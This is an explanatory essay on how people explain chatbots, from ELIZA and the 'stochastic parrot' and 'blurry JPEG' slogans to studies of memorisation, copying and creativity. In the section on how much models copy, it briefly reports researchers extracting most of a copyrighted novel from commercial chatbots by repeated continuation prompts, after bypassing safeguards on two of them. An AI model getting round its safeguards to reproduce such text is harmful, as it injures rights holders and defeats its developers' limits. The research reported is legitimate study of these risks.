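*Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys in the United States in which people defined AI in their own words. Those who trusted AI more gave more positive definitions. Definitions also varied with the setting. Workers who were asked about AI in the workplace emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to various everyday technologies. A person may therefore have several explanations of AI and use whichever suits the question.

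Trust in AI and respect for its capability can also change in opposite directions over time. During the period Cheng and colleagues studied, the average warmth of people's metaphors for AI rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%, even though the models were improving.

### Feeling that one understands

Several of CNTI's interviewees struggled to explain why they thought a chatbot was biased or neutral. "Where does it get the information?" one asked. "I don't know…" Psychologists have studied this experience with much simpler things than chatbots. They use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain how something works.

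Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next.
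4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an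 AI system. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when it comes from a source they consider authoritative.

A phrase such as "it's trained on the whole internet" can produce the same feeling. The listener has already seen the chatbot's fluent answers, so mentioning an enormous quantity of text seems to explain them. The phrase leaves out what training changes, what remains of the text afterwards, and how the software gets from a question to the first word of a reply. Someone who imagines a giant database and someone who knows about weights and probabilities could both use the phrase and might not notice that they disagree.

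"It predicts the next word" is more informative, because it at least describes what the model does at each step. But it doesn't explain how the model makes its predictions, and most people who repeat the phrase probably couldn't explain that either.

*ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024) applies the test to a chatbot in a spring 2023 study of 170 school and university students, none of whom were majoring in computer science. The students rated how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to hand in ready-made text from it as part of an assignment, and how morally acceptable they found this. Then 80 wrote a step-by-step explanation of how ChatGPT produces its responses, while the other 90 read a university's warning against using AI-generated text. Afterward, everyone answered the three questions again.

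Before either task, students rated their understanding at 4.2 out of 7 on average. Those who gave higher ratings were more willing to hand in ChatGPT's text, so the researchers had some reason to hope that lowering students' confidence would make them less willing to cheat. Students who wrote an explanation then rated their understanding lower, but they were no less likely to say they would hand in the text, and their moral judgement of doing so did not change.

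About 36% of the explanations described what ChatGPT is for or how to use it, as in "I ask it questions and it answers me". The instructions may have influenced the other explanations. They told students to consider how information from ChatGPT "is selected, verified, and worded", which implies that it chooses and checks facts. A student with no idea how ChatGPT works could easily have concluded from this wording that it looks up its answers.

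The result is fairly weak evidence against the idea that people will stop using chatbots once they realise how little they understand them. Students' average willingness to hand in ChatGPT's text started at only 2.9 out of 7, so it had limited room to fall. Elsayed and Verheyen also did not ask whether students trusted the text to be accurate, and a student with a deadline might hand in an essay without trusting it.

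The students may have lowered their ratings because they lost some confidence in their ability to explain things, rather than because they discovered anything about ChatGPT. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so students asked to explain a zipper might have lowered their ratings of ChatGPT too.

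In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied an AI system that assessed the risk of loans and came with explanations of its predictions. According to Elsayed and Verheyen, most participants who had to explain how the system made these assessments also reported less understanding afterwards. *Overconfidence without Understanding* is about people who get explanations of other subjects from ChatGPT, so it doesn't test whether they understand the chatbot itself.

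The students who read the university's warning rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher afterwards, although the warning did not explain how ChatGPT works. They may have assumed that the researchers expected an increase. Elsayed and Verheyen also suggest that reading anything about ChatGPT may have made students feel they understood it better. If so, a short slogan that people hear often could have the same effect.

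## Where "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" came from

Many of the slogans people repeat about chatbots began as attempts to make machine writing seem less impressive. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early attempt in *ELIZA* (1966), a paper explaining how his own program, also called ELIZA, held typed conversations in ordinary English. People often call the program the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) he meant it as a platform for research into how people and machines converse.

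### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA's best-known script, or set of rules, imitated a psychotherapist. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a user complains that men are all alike, and ELIZA asks in what way. The user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program answers "Your boyfriend made you come here".

That second reply took little more than exchanging "my" for "your" and "me" for "you". Others took a few more steps. Weizenbaum's worked example starts from the sentence "You are very helpful":

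1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds one, "you". It also swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. Each keyword has a list of templates. The first template for "you" requires the phrase "I remind you of", so it doesn't fit.
3. The next template requires "I are", with any words before and after. This one fits, and the program sets aside the words "very helpful".
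4. The program adds those words to a stock phrase and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records which stock phrase it used, so that the next sentence to fit this template gets a different one.

When a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA used the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" could outrank "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. ELIZA could then print a question about who that was. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on", or returned to an earlier remark containing "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

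Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same of the program, so they supplied much of its apparent understanding themselves.

### Whether an explanation removes the magic

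Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's workings in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from a shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. He wanted his paper to make readers reassess ELIZA in this way.

His claim can be treated as a hypothesis that people who are told plainly how a program works will think it less intelligent than people who aren't. Researchers have since tested versions of this hypothesis on language models. It concerns respect for the program's capability and makes no direct prediction about whether people will trust the program, feel threatened by it or enjoy using it.

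A patient reader of the 1966 paper on ELIZA could work out some of the program's replies by hand, and so might think they could have written it. Someone who learns only that a language model predicts the next word is unlikely to think that about the model.

Weizenbaum reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, though he did not say whether anyone had shown them the program's rules. According to a later account in IEEE Spectrum, users confided in ELIZA about their lives and relationships, and still felt close to it after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur*, that a short exposure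 to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

These are anecdotes, and they don't quite contradict the hypothesis. The secretary may have thought ELIZA was very simple and still liked typing out her troubles, as people do in a diary, and it wouldn't be delusional to want privacy for that. An explanation could lower someone's opinion of a program's intelligence without changing how they feel while using it. Some of the chatbot users Shi and colleagues interviewed also reacted in ways that didn't match what they believed.

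According to *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum framed the inquiries in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) around the idea that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. Ten years earlier he had explained one simple program, and now he was arguing about what computers in general can and cannot do. People who repeat the modern slogans often go from explaining a program to making this kind of general claim in a single sentence.

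### The AI effect

People also stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI research, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics answered that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People often misquote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which makes a remark about how we define intelligence sound like a joke about a research field.

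Chess is the usual example. For much of the twentieth century, people thought it required intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Many commentators dismissed the win as brute force.

Changing one's mind about what shows intelligence can be reasonable, though AI researchers often tell this story as a complaint about moving goalposts. Before Deep Blue, someone could believe that only a mind with broad abilities could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue played at that level and could do nothing else, so that belief was wrong, and chess became weaker evidence of general intelligence. Whether fluent writing should also count as weaker evidence depends on what a model has to do to write well, which experts dispute.

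The AI effect differs from Weizenbaum's hypothesis because it can occur when a machine succeeds at a task, even if nobody explains how the machine works. With Deep Blue, people learned both that a computer had won at chess and that it had won by searching, so nobody can tell which of these made chess seem less impressive.

### Just autocomplete

"Just autocomplete" doesn't come from a famous original argument. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word also uses a language model, usually a much smaller one, so the comparison is fair as a description of the task, which is predicting the next word. Adding "just" implies that nothing more is worth knowing. Lin treats the phrase and "stochastic parrots" as one misconception, because people who use either one mistake a description of the first stage of a model's training for a description of the finished product, including its tools.

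### Stochastic parrots

The best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper that was mostly about other things. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had been co-leading Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed herself Shmargaret Shmitchell.

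They argued that the environmental harms of ever larger models would fall hardest on marginalised communities, which were also the least likely to benefit. Huge collections of internet text over-represented dominant views, and their size made it difficult to know what was in them. The researchers recommended that developers weigh these harms first, select and document their training data instead of taking everything on the web, and explore research directions other than making models larger.

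"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but without reference to meaning. Bender had made the underlying argument in 2020 with the linguist Alexander Koller, in what Weil's *New York* magazine profile of her calls the octopus paper. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has only ever encountered words.

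The authors also worried about how readers would respond to generated text. In an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender recalled that they expected people to assume an accountable person stood behind it. Weizenbaum had seen ELIZA's users make much the same mistake. The warning was somewhat early. In late 2020, engineers mainly used language models inside larger systems. In speech transcription, for example, a model helped choose the most likely wording, but the information came from the speaker. Bender said the authors felt they were "on thin ice" in writing about generated text at all.

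"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, whose managers objected to it. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft and described it after Gebru left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the paper drew so much attention because Google had connected it to the firing. As a result, researchers already knew the phrase "stochastic parrot" well when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

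Most people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" leave out the 2021 paper's argument about size, costs and data. Wikipedia's *Stochastic parrot* article defines the phrase as a "disparaging metaphor" for systems that mimic text statistically without real understanding. That definition fits how people use the phrase now, but it covers only one part of the paper.

They also tend to lose the meaning of "stochastic", which means choosing at random according to probabilities. Without it, listeners picture a bird that repeats exactly what it has heard, but Bender means that the model parrots its training data "but not verbatim". She thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

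### A blurry JPEG of the web

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there noticed that three rooms with different areas on a floor plan were all labelled 14.13 square metres on the copy. To save memory, the machine had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. The mistake was hard to notice because the wrong numbers were sharp.

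Chiang compared ChatGPT to this kind of compression, which saves space by discarding detail. The model keeps an approximation of its training text and fills the gaps with something plausible. On this view, an invented fact is like the wrong room size. Chiang also thought that the loss of detail made ChatGPT seem cleverer than a chatbot that could only quote web pages exactly. A student who puts a textbook into other words likewise appears to have understood it rather than memorised it.

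He doubted that a paraphrase of the web was much use to people who could still use the web itself, and he advised writers against starting from a blurry copy of other people's work. But he did not claim that compression rules out understanding. He pointed out that the best way to shrink a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program instead. He took the arithmetic mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a sign that it had not worked out those rules, which leaves open whether a better model could.

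People who know only the title miss that possibility. Because a JPEG is a stored file, they may also conclude that a chatbot contains a poor copy of the web and looks things up in it. Chiang used the phrase to discourage awe, but it could strengthen the lookup account.

### Bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in 2024, using the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but for Frankfurt's bullshitter, the "truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him" (quoted in Bareis, 2026, *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*).

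Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that resembles human writing, without regard for whether it is true. They distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They were confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Whether it also produces the hard kind is more controversial, because that depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions.

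They mainly objected to the word "hallucination", because policymakers and the public might take it to mean that a chatbot tries to perceive the world and occasionally misperceives it. Bender dislikes the word for similar reasons. She told Costello and colleagues that it makes chatbots sound mostly right, when in her view they only ever predict a likely next word and are right by chance.

In everyday speech, though, "bullshit" means something false or worthless. In Frankfurt's sense, a correct answer can also be bullshit, because the term describes the speaker's attitude to the truth. Someone who hears "bullshit generator", checks ten answers and finds them all correct may reasonably reject the slogan as they understood it, but they haven't tested what the three philosophers claimed.

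Bareis applies Frankfurt's idea to the people who promote chatbots instead of to the software. The study examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. It concludes that promoters ignored the difference between fact and belief more than they lied, and that they presented language models as if they were sources of knowledge. Critics coined or adopted the slogans partly in response to this sort of publicity.

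### How people use the phrases now

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u" a few days after the company released ChatGPT. The post is still one of the best-known replies to the phrase, and Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* quotes it while discussing whether the metaphor is useful. Altman applied the description to people as well as language models, which removes the contrast between them that made it deflating.

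Bender read the post as an attempt to belittle human beings so that OpenAI could make bigger claims for its products. Robert Farrow, one of her interviewers in Bender and colleagues, raised a friendlier version of the comparison. He had told a philosophy professor that chatbots produce one word after another, and the professor had joked that he did too. Bender answered that people always experience words together with meanings, while a language model's training data consists only of sequences of letters. People and models do learn differently in this way, but the difference does not settle what a model can learn from the letters.

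Bender has returned to this reply several times. In lecture slides (Bender, 2025), she introduces a discussion of dehumanisation by asking how anyone knows that she isn't just a stochastic parrot. In her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people. She considers "stochastic parrot" a plain description of a language model but a serious insult to a person.

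Other opponents, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sébastien Bubeck, reject the phrase even as a description of the software. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Bubeck, of OpenAI, led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. He debated Bender on whether chatbots understand, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. The organisers used the two slogans to define the sides, which left little room for the view that a model can lack human understanding and still be very capable.

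Supporters of the phrase also disagree with one another. The Cognitive Resonance essay argues that language models are stochastic parrots and that the metaphor is useful. In a later comment, Cognitive Resonance reports that two of the phrase's creators attacked this defence as flawed.

Some critics of the industry still explain language models to reduce awe, much as Weizenbaum did. In November 2026 the podcaster Gil Duran interviewed Gebru about AI companies' talk of a godlike superintelligence, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). He asks whether this talk is a marketing scheme to seize resources and power, and promises listeners an explanation of what language models "actually are". The explanation is part of an argument about data centres and the power of technology companies, which is closer to the purpose of the 2021 paper than most uses of the slogan are. TIME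 similarly portrays Bender as a myth buster and quotes her as saying that anyone who expects a system to learn things absent from its training data is "expecting magic".

Publishers use similar ideas to warn researchers. Lin cites a policy from the Association for Psychological Science, which says that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He thinks this wording encourages editors to see models as mere text generators and to forget that AI products can check sources. That statement is true, however, because it describes only what models can do. His criticism better fits the policy's claim that models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", which turns a warning about errors into a general claim about the limits of AI.

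By October 2026, even sympathetic readers were unsure what "stochastic parrot" meant. In *🎯🦜*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, went through the original passage line by line and called it "an increasingly contested analogy". He takes the phrase to mean "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". He accepts most of the passage but questions its claim that generated text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Companies now use human feedback to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader, so he thinks the text does reflect some idea of one. He defends the passage's claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. He acknowledges the easy rebuttal that much of the internet consists of people doing exactly that, but replies that the data contains their words, not their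 intent.

In his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio also said he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which models use tools and other models to work through a task. He prefers "stochastic flocks", which keeps the element of chance but reflects the possibility that a description of one model may not fit many working together.

Mitchell published her own update in 2026 and denied in its title that AI is a stochastic parrot. The original claim was about language models, and "AI" covers much more than those. Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

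Bender has not withdrawn the 2021 argument, but she has conceded that "stochastic parrot" is a problem now that so many people use chatbots for information, especially because few of them know what "stochastic" means. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing software by what people build it or use it to do, in terms that need no explanation. Bender's own alternative, "synthetic text extruding machine", avoids both "stochastic" and "parrot" but explains even less about how the machine selects words.

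## How accurate the pattern-matching explanation is

People who say that a chatbot "only matches patterns in its training data" may mean that it copies stored passages, that it blends everything it has read into an average, or that it applies general rules it has learned to new cases. The same model can do all three at different times, but they imply very different abilities. A system that could only copy could not answer a question that nobody had answered before. "Matching patterns" would also be a fair description of a system that had worked out the rules of arithmetic from examples, and that system could do sums that nobody had ever written down.

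| What "pattern matching" might mean | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying stored passages | Long word-for-word matches with the training text | Good answers with no long match anywhere in the training text |
| Blending or averaging | Typical, similar answers whatever the prompt and settings | Rare or specific answers when the prompt calls for them |
| Applying general rules | Correct answers to cases unlike any in the training text | Failure when someone changes the details of a familiar problem |

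The evidence on these claims comes from studies of models, not of people's attitudes. It can show whether people who use the pattern-matching explanation to infer a chatbot's abilities are likely to be right, but not whether that inference changes their trust.

### What the slogans get right

Three of the misconceptions Lin describes are versions of the pattern-matching explanation, and he thinks each is partly true. For example, "just autocomplete" is a fair description of pretraining.

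A language model learns probabilities, and a chatbot product draws text from them. People who say a chatbot gives "the average of the internet" confuse the two. Suppose half the ghost stories in the training data end with the ghost at peace and half with everyone dead. A model that has learned this well gives the two endings about even odds, so a story drawn from it would have one ending or the other rather than a blend of both. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so a request for something bleak will shift them.

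Lin blames bland writing mostly on companies' choices, such as low temperatures, fine-tuning that favours generic phrasing, and the same standing instructions for every user. A low temperature does have this effect because it favours the most likely words.

Some of his evidence is irrelevant. He cites PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, which answered specialist questions with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts. This shows how much a search tool can add, but accurate answers can still be bland. The studies of writers and artists that he summarises are more relevant. In one, stories that people wrote with a language model's help were rated more creative but were more like one another. In a dataset of more than 4 million artworks, average novelty fell when creators used AI, but the most novel work became more novel among those who explored ideas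 successfully. AI systems therefore do tend to blend when used as people often use them, but this is not a fixed limit on what they can produce.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* They count a model as creative if an evaluator can't tell its work from that of a plausible human creator. They prove that a model can meet this standard if it fits enough human work together with the circumstances in which people made it. A model that ignored those circumstances would average over them. But the proof depends on that condition, and much of the disagreement is about how well real models fit their data.

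Lin agrees that models can memorise and reproduce pieces of their training data, especially boilerplate and famous passages. He objects to picturing the model as a giant lookup table, because a chatbot can draw on its weights, the conversation so far, and documents outside the model. A chatbot that quotes a web page it has just retrieved is copying, but not from its training data. He thinks most output recombines patterns from many sources, and that one should check whether a given passage is a copy. He also worries that publishers' warnings about copied text distract from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase or borrowing the structure of someone's argument.

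### How to measure copying

Researchers usually look for copying by counting the word sequences that an output shares with a source. The result can depend on how long a sequence must be to count as a match, as an example in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows. George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* contains the sentence "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood." When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continue the book from its opening, one of its sentences began "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt". Both extracts have nine words, but they share only the first five, so they match only if the minimum length is five words or fewer.

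| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in Martin's sentence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 3 words | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 5 words | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 words | 4 | 0 | 0% |

One of the three-word matches is "emerged from the", which must occur in thousands of books and is no evidence of copying by itself. Ahmed and colleagues count only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, so by their measure the overlap here is zero. Their rule keeps them from mistaking coincidence for copying, but it also misses close paraphrase. A reader of the novel would notice that GPT-4.1 has retold the scene. Two sentences later, Martin's figure is also tall and gaunt.

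Researchers can search all of a model's training data when it is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares answers from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. For each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of text starting there that also occurs word for word in the training text. It then drops any run inside a longer one, keeps those that are longest and have the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

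The search takes about four and a half seconds because the researchers have already sorted the training text alphabetically from every starting point. The tool can go straight to the right place, as a person does with a dictionary.

In a Tolkien-style story by OLMo, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" with fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A common phrase can match a document that didn't influence the output, and documents that did may share no long phrase with it.

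### How much models copy

Models rarely copy long passages from their training data when the prompt is an ordinary sentence. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked 200,000 outputs from three open base models against the models' full training data. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

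When the prompt was a sentence that didn't occur in the training data, 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens (roughly 38 words) from the training text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% did. With no prompt, the figure ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the collection of text. The long matches produced without a prompt were mostly licences, computer code and formulaic text, much of which occurs many times in the training data.

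Barmina and colleagues set the threshold at 50 tokens because short matches are weak evidence of copying. Even their own prompts, which did not appear in the training data as whole sentences, shared runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with it. Their results may not carry over to chatbots, since fine-tuning could make copying more or less common.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave everyday writing tasks to the leading chatbots of the time and searched a large collection of web pages for matching text. On average, 8% to 15% of a chatbot's text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. More than half of the human texts they used for comparison contained no such string.

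But fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and some of the matching strings were common phrases. About one output in 40 contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. Explanations and tutorials overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing did. Some of the most extreme matches were in plagiarised film reviews written by people.

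Models can store much more text than they normally reproduce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

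Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but the share varied widely between books. It had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book. When they tried their method on books published after the model's training, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so the matches in older books weren't luck.

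Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave chatbots the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1.

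The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to continue the text, but not Gemini or Grok. Settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. All four companies have since released newer models.

Copying therefore explains some passages but not AI writing in general. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to the council about a broken streetlight is very unlikely to get a stored letter. Copying is more likely when someone asks for a passage from a famous novel, because the training data probably contains the novel, or long quotations from it, many times.

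### New wording and creative wording

Some researchers have measured creativity by n-gram novelty, which is how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a huge collection of other text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers closely read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 that two versions of OLMo had written from summaries of the originals. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in context.

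The writers called only about 9% of expressions creative in the quarter with the highest n-gram novelty, though they rarely found anything original. Only about 7% of all their ratings described an expression as novel. Each standard deviation of n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative, but a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", whose word sequences are fairly common. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was far more novel, but a writer thought it made no sense in its context.

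In OLMo's passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but the human fiction showed no such pattern. This gives the blending claim some support, since the models wrote most sensibly when they stayed close to familiar wording. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the human authors' odds of producing a creative expression, but that result rests on four writers' judgements of five passages from each model. The human authors had also been published in the *New Yorker*, which makes them a demanding comparison.

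New wording is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that a model has applied a rule or had a good idea, since nonsense usually has new wording too.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Output alone can't always show how a model produced it, so some researchers examine the numbers a model computes along the way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked, among other things, how a system that produces one token at a time writes rhyming verse. They expected it to improvise until the end of a line and only then choose a word that rhymes.

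They gave the model a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Its next line ended in "rabbit". To find out when it had settled on that word, they took these steps:

1. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Its components, called features, each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea.
2. They traced which features influenced one another and the final output.
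3. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.
4. They changed those features in the original model and let it write the line again.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. An early trace of "rabbit" might have been a side effect, but the study is persuasive because changing that trace altered both the ending and the words leading up to it.

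The model still produced one token at a time, so the study doesn't refute next-word prediction. It shows that working out the next word can involve a word that comes much later, which is evidence against the idea that a model deals only with the word immediately ahead. The model could still have learned to rhyme from patterns, because in many couplets the end of one line helps predict the end of the next.

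The substitute is also only an approximation. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases from one model, which their company sells. Choosing a rhyme a few words in advance is also much simpler than planning an essay.

### Whether predicting words limits what a model can do

A low-level description of a chatbot can be completely accurate and still leave open what the whole system can do. Many people argue that because a chatbot only predicts words, it cannot reason, write anything original, or solve a problem that people haven't already solved. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not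 think because it is only cells firing. Critics must also show that no system that works by predicting words could have these abilities.

This objection doesn't show that language models can reason, just as hammers and strings don't produce harmony unless they are arranged properly. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the most sceptical view, that models are like Blockhead, and looking for evidence against it. Blockhead is an imaginary machine, described by the philosopher Ned Block, whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible question. It would talk just like a person, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks up its answers.

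Testing whether a model is a Blockhead requires questions whose answers were not in its training data, because correct answers to questions it has already seen answered prove little. Such questions are hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a network on an artificial language. In a dataset called SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and is then tested on combinations that weren't in its training examples. Early networks did poorly on these tests. Later networks of the same general type as today's language models reached good to perfect accuracy, often after researchers changed the networks' design or added training examples. So such networks can learn rules and apply them to new combinations, but these results don't show whether a particular chatbot has learned the rules of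 tax law.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a language model is also a question answerer and an adviser. They say people call a model a token predictor instead of a number cruncher, though both are equally accurate, because developers adjust its numbers for the purpose of predicting tokens. But developers then train the model further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning those descriptions apply too. The three writers compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to adapt it for children.

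They also argue that "just prediction" leaves too much unexplained. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the baseball model can't help someone whisk an egg.

The Play-Doh argument is more useful for deciding what to call a model than for judging what it can do, because a model that advises badly still counts as an adviser. But Grzankowski and colleagues think the label has consequences. They write that if everyone were convinced that AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why such systems might threaten humanity's existence. They have not tested whether people who hold this belief feel less threatened.

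Some critics offer evidence of a limit. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes certain planning failures to next-token training, not to the design of the network. During this training, a model is given all the earlier correct steps of a solution when it predicts the next one.

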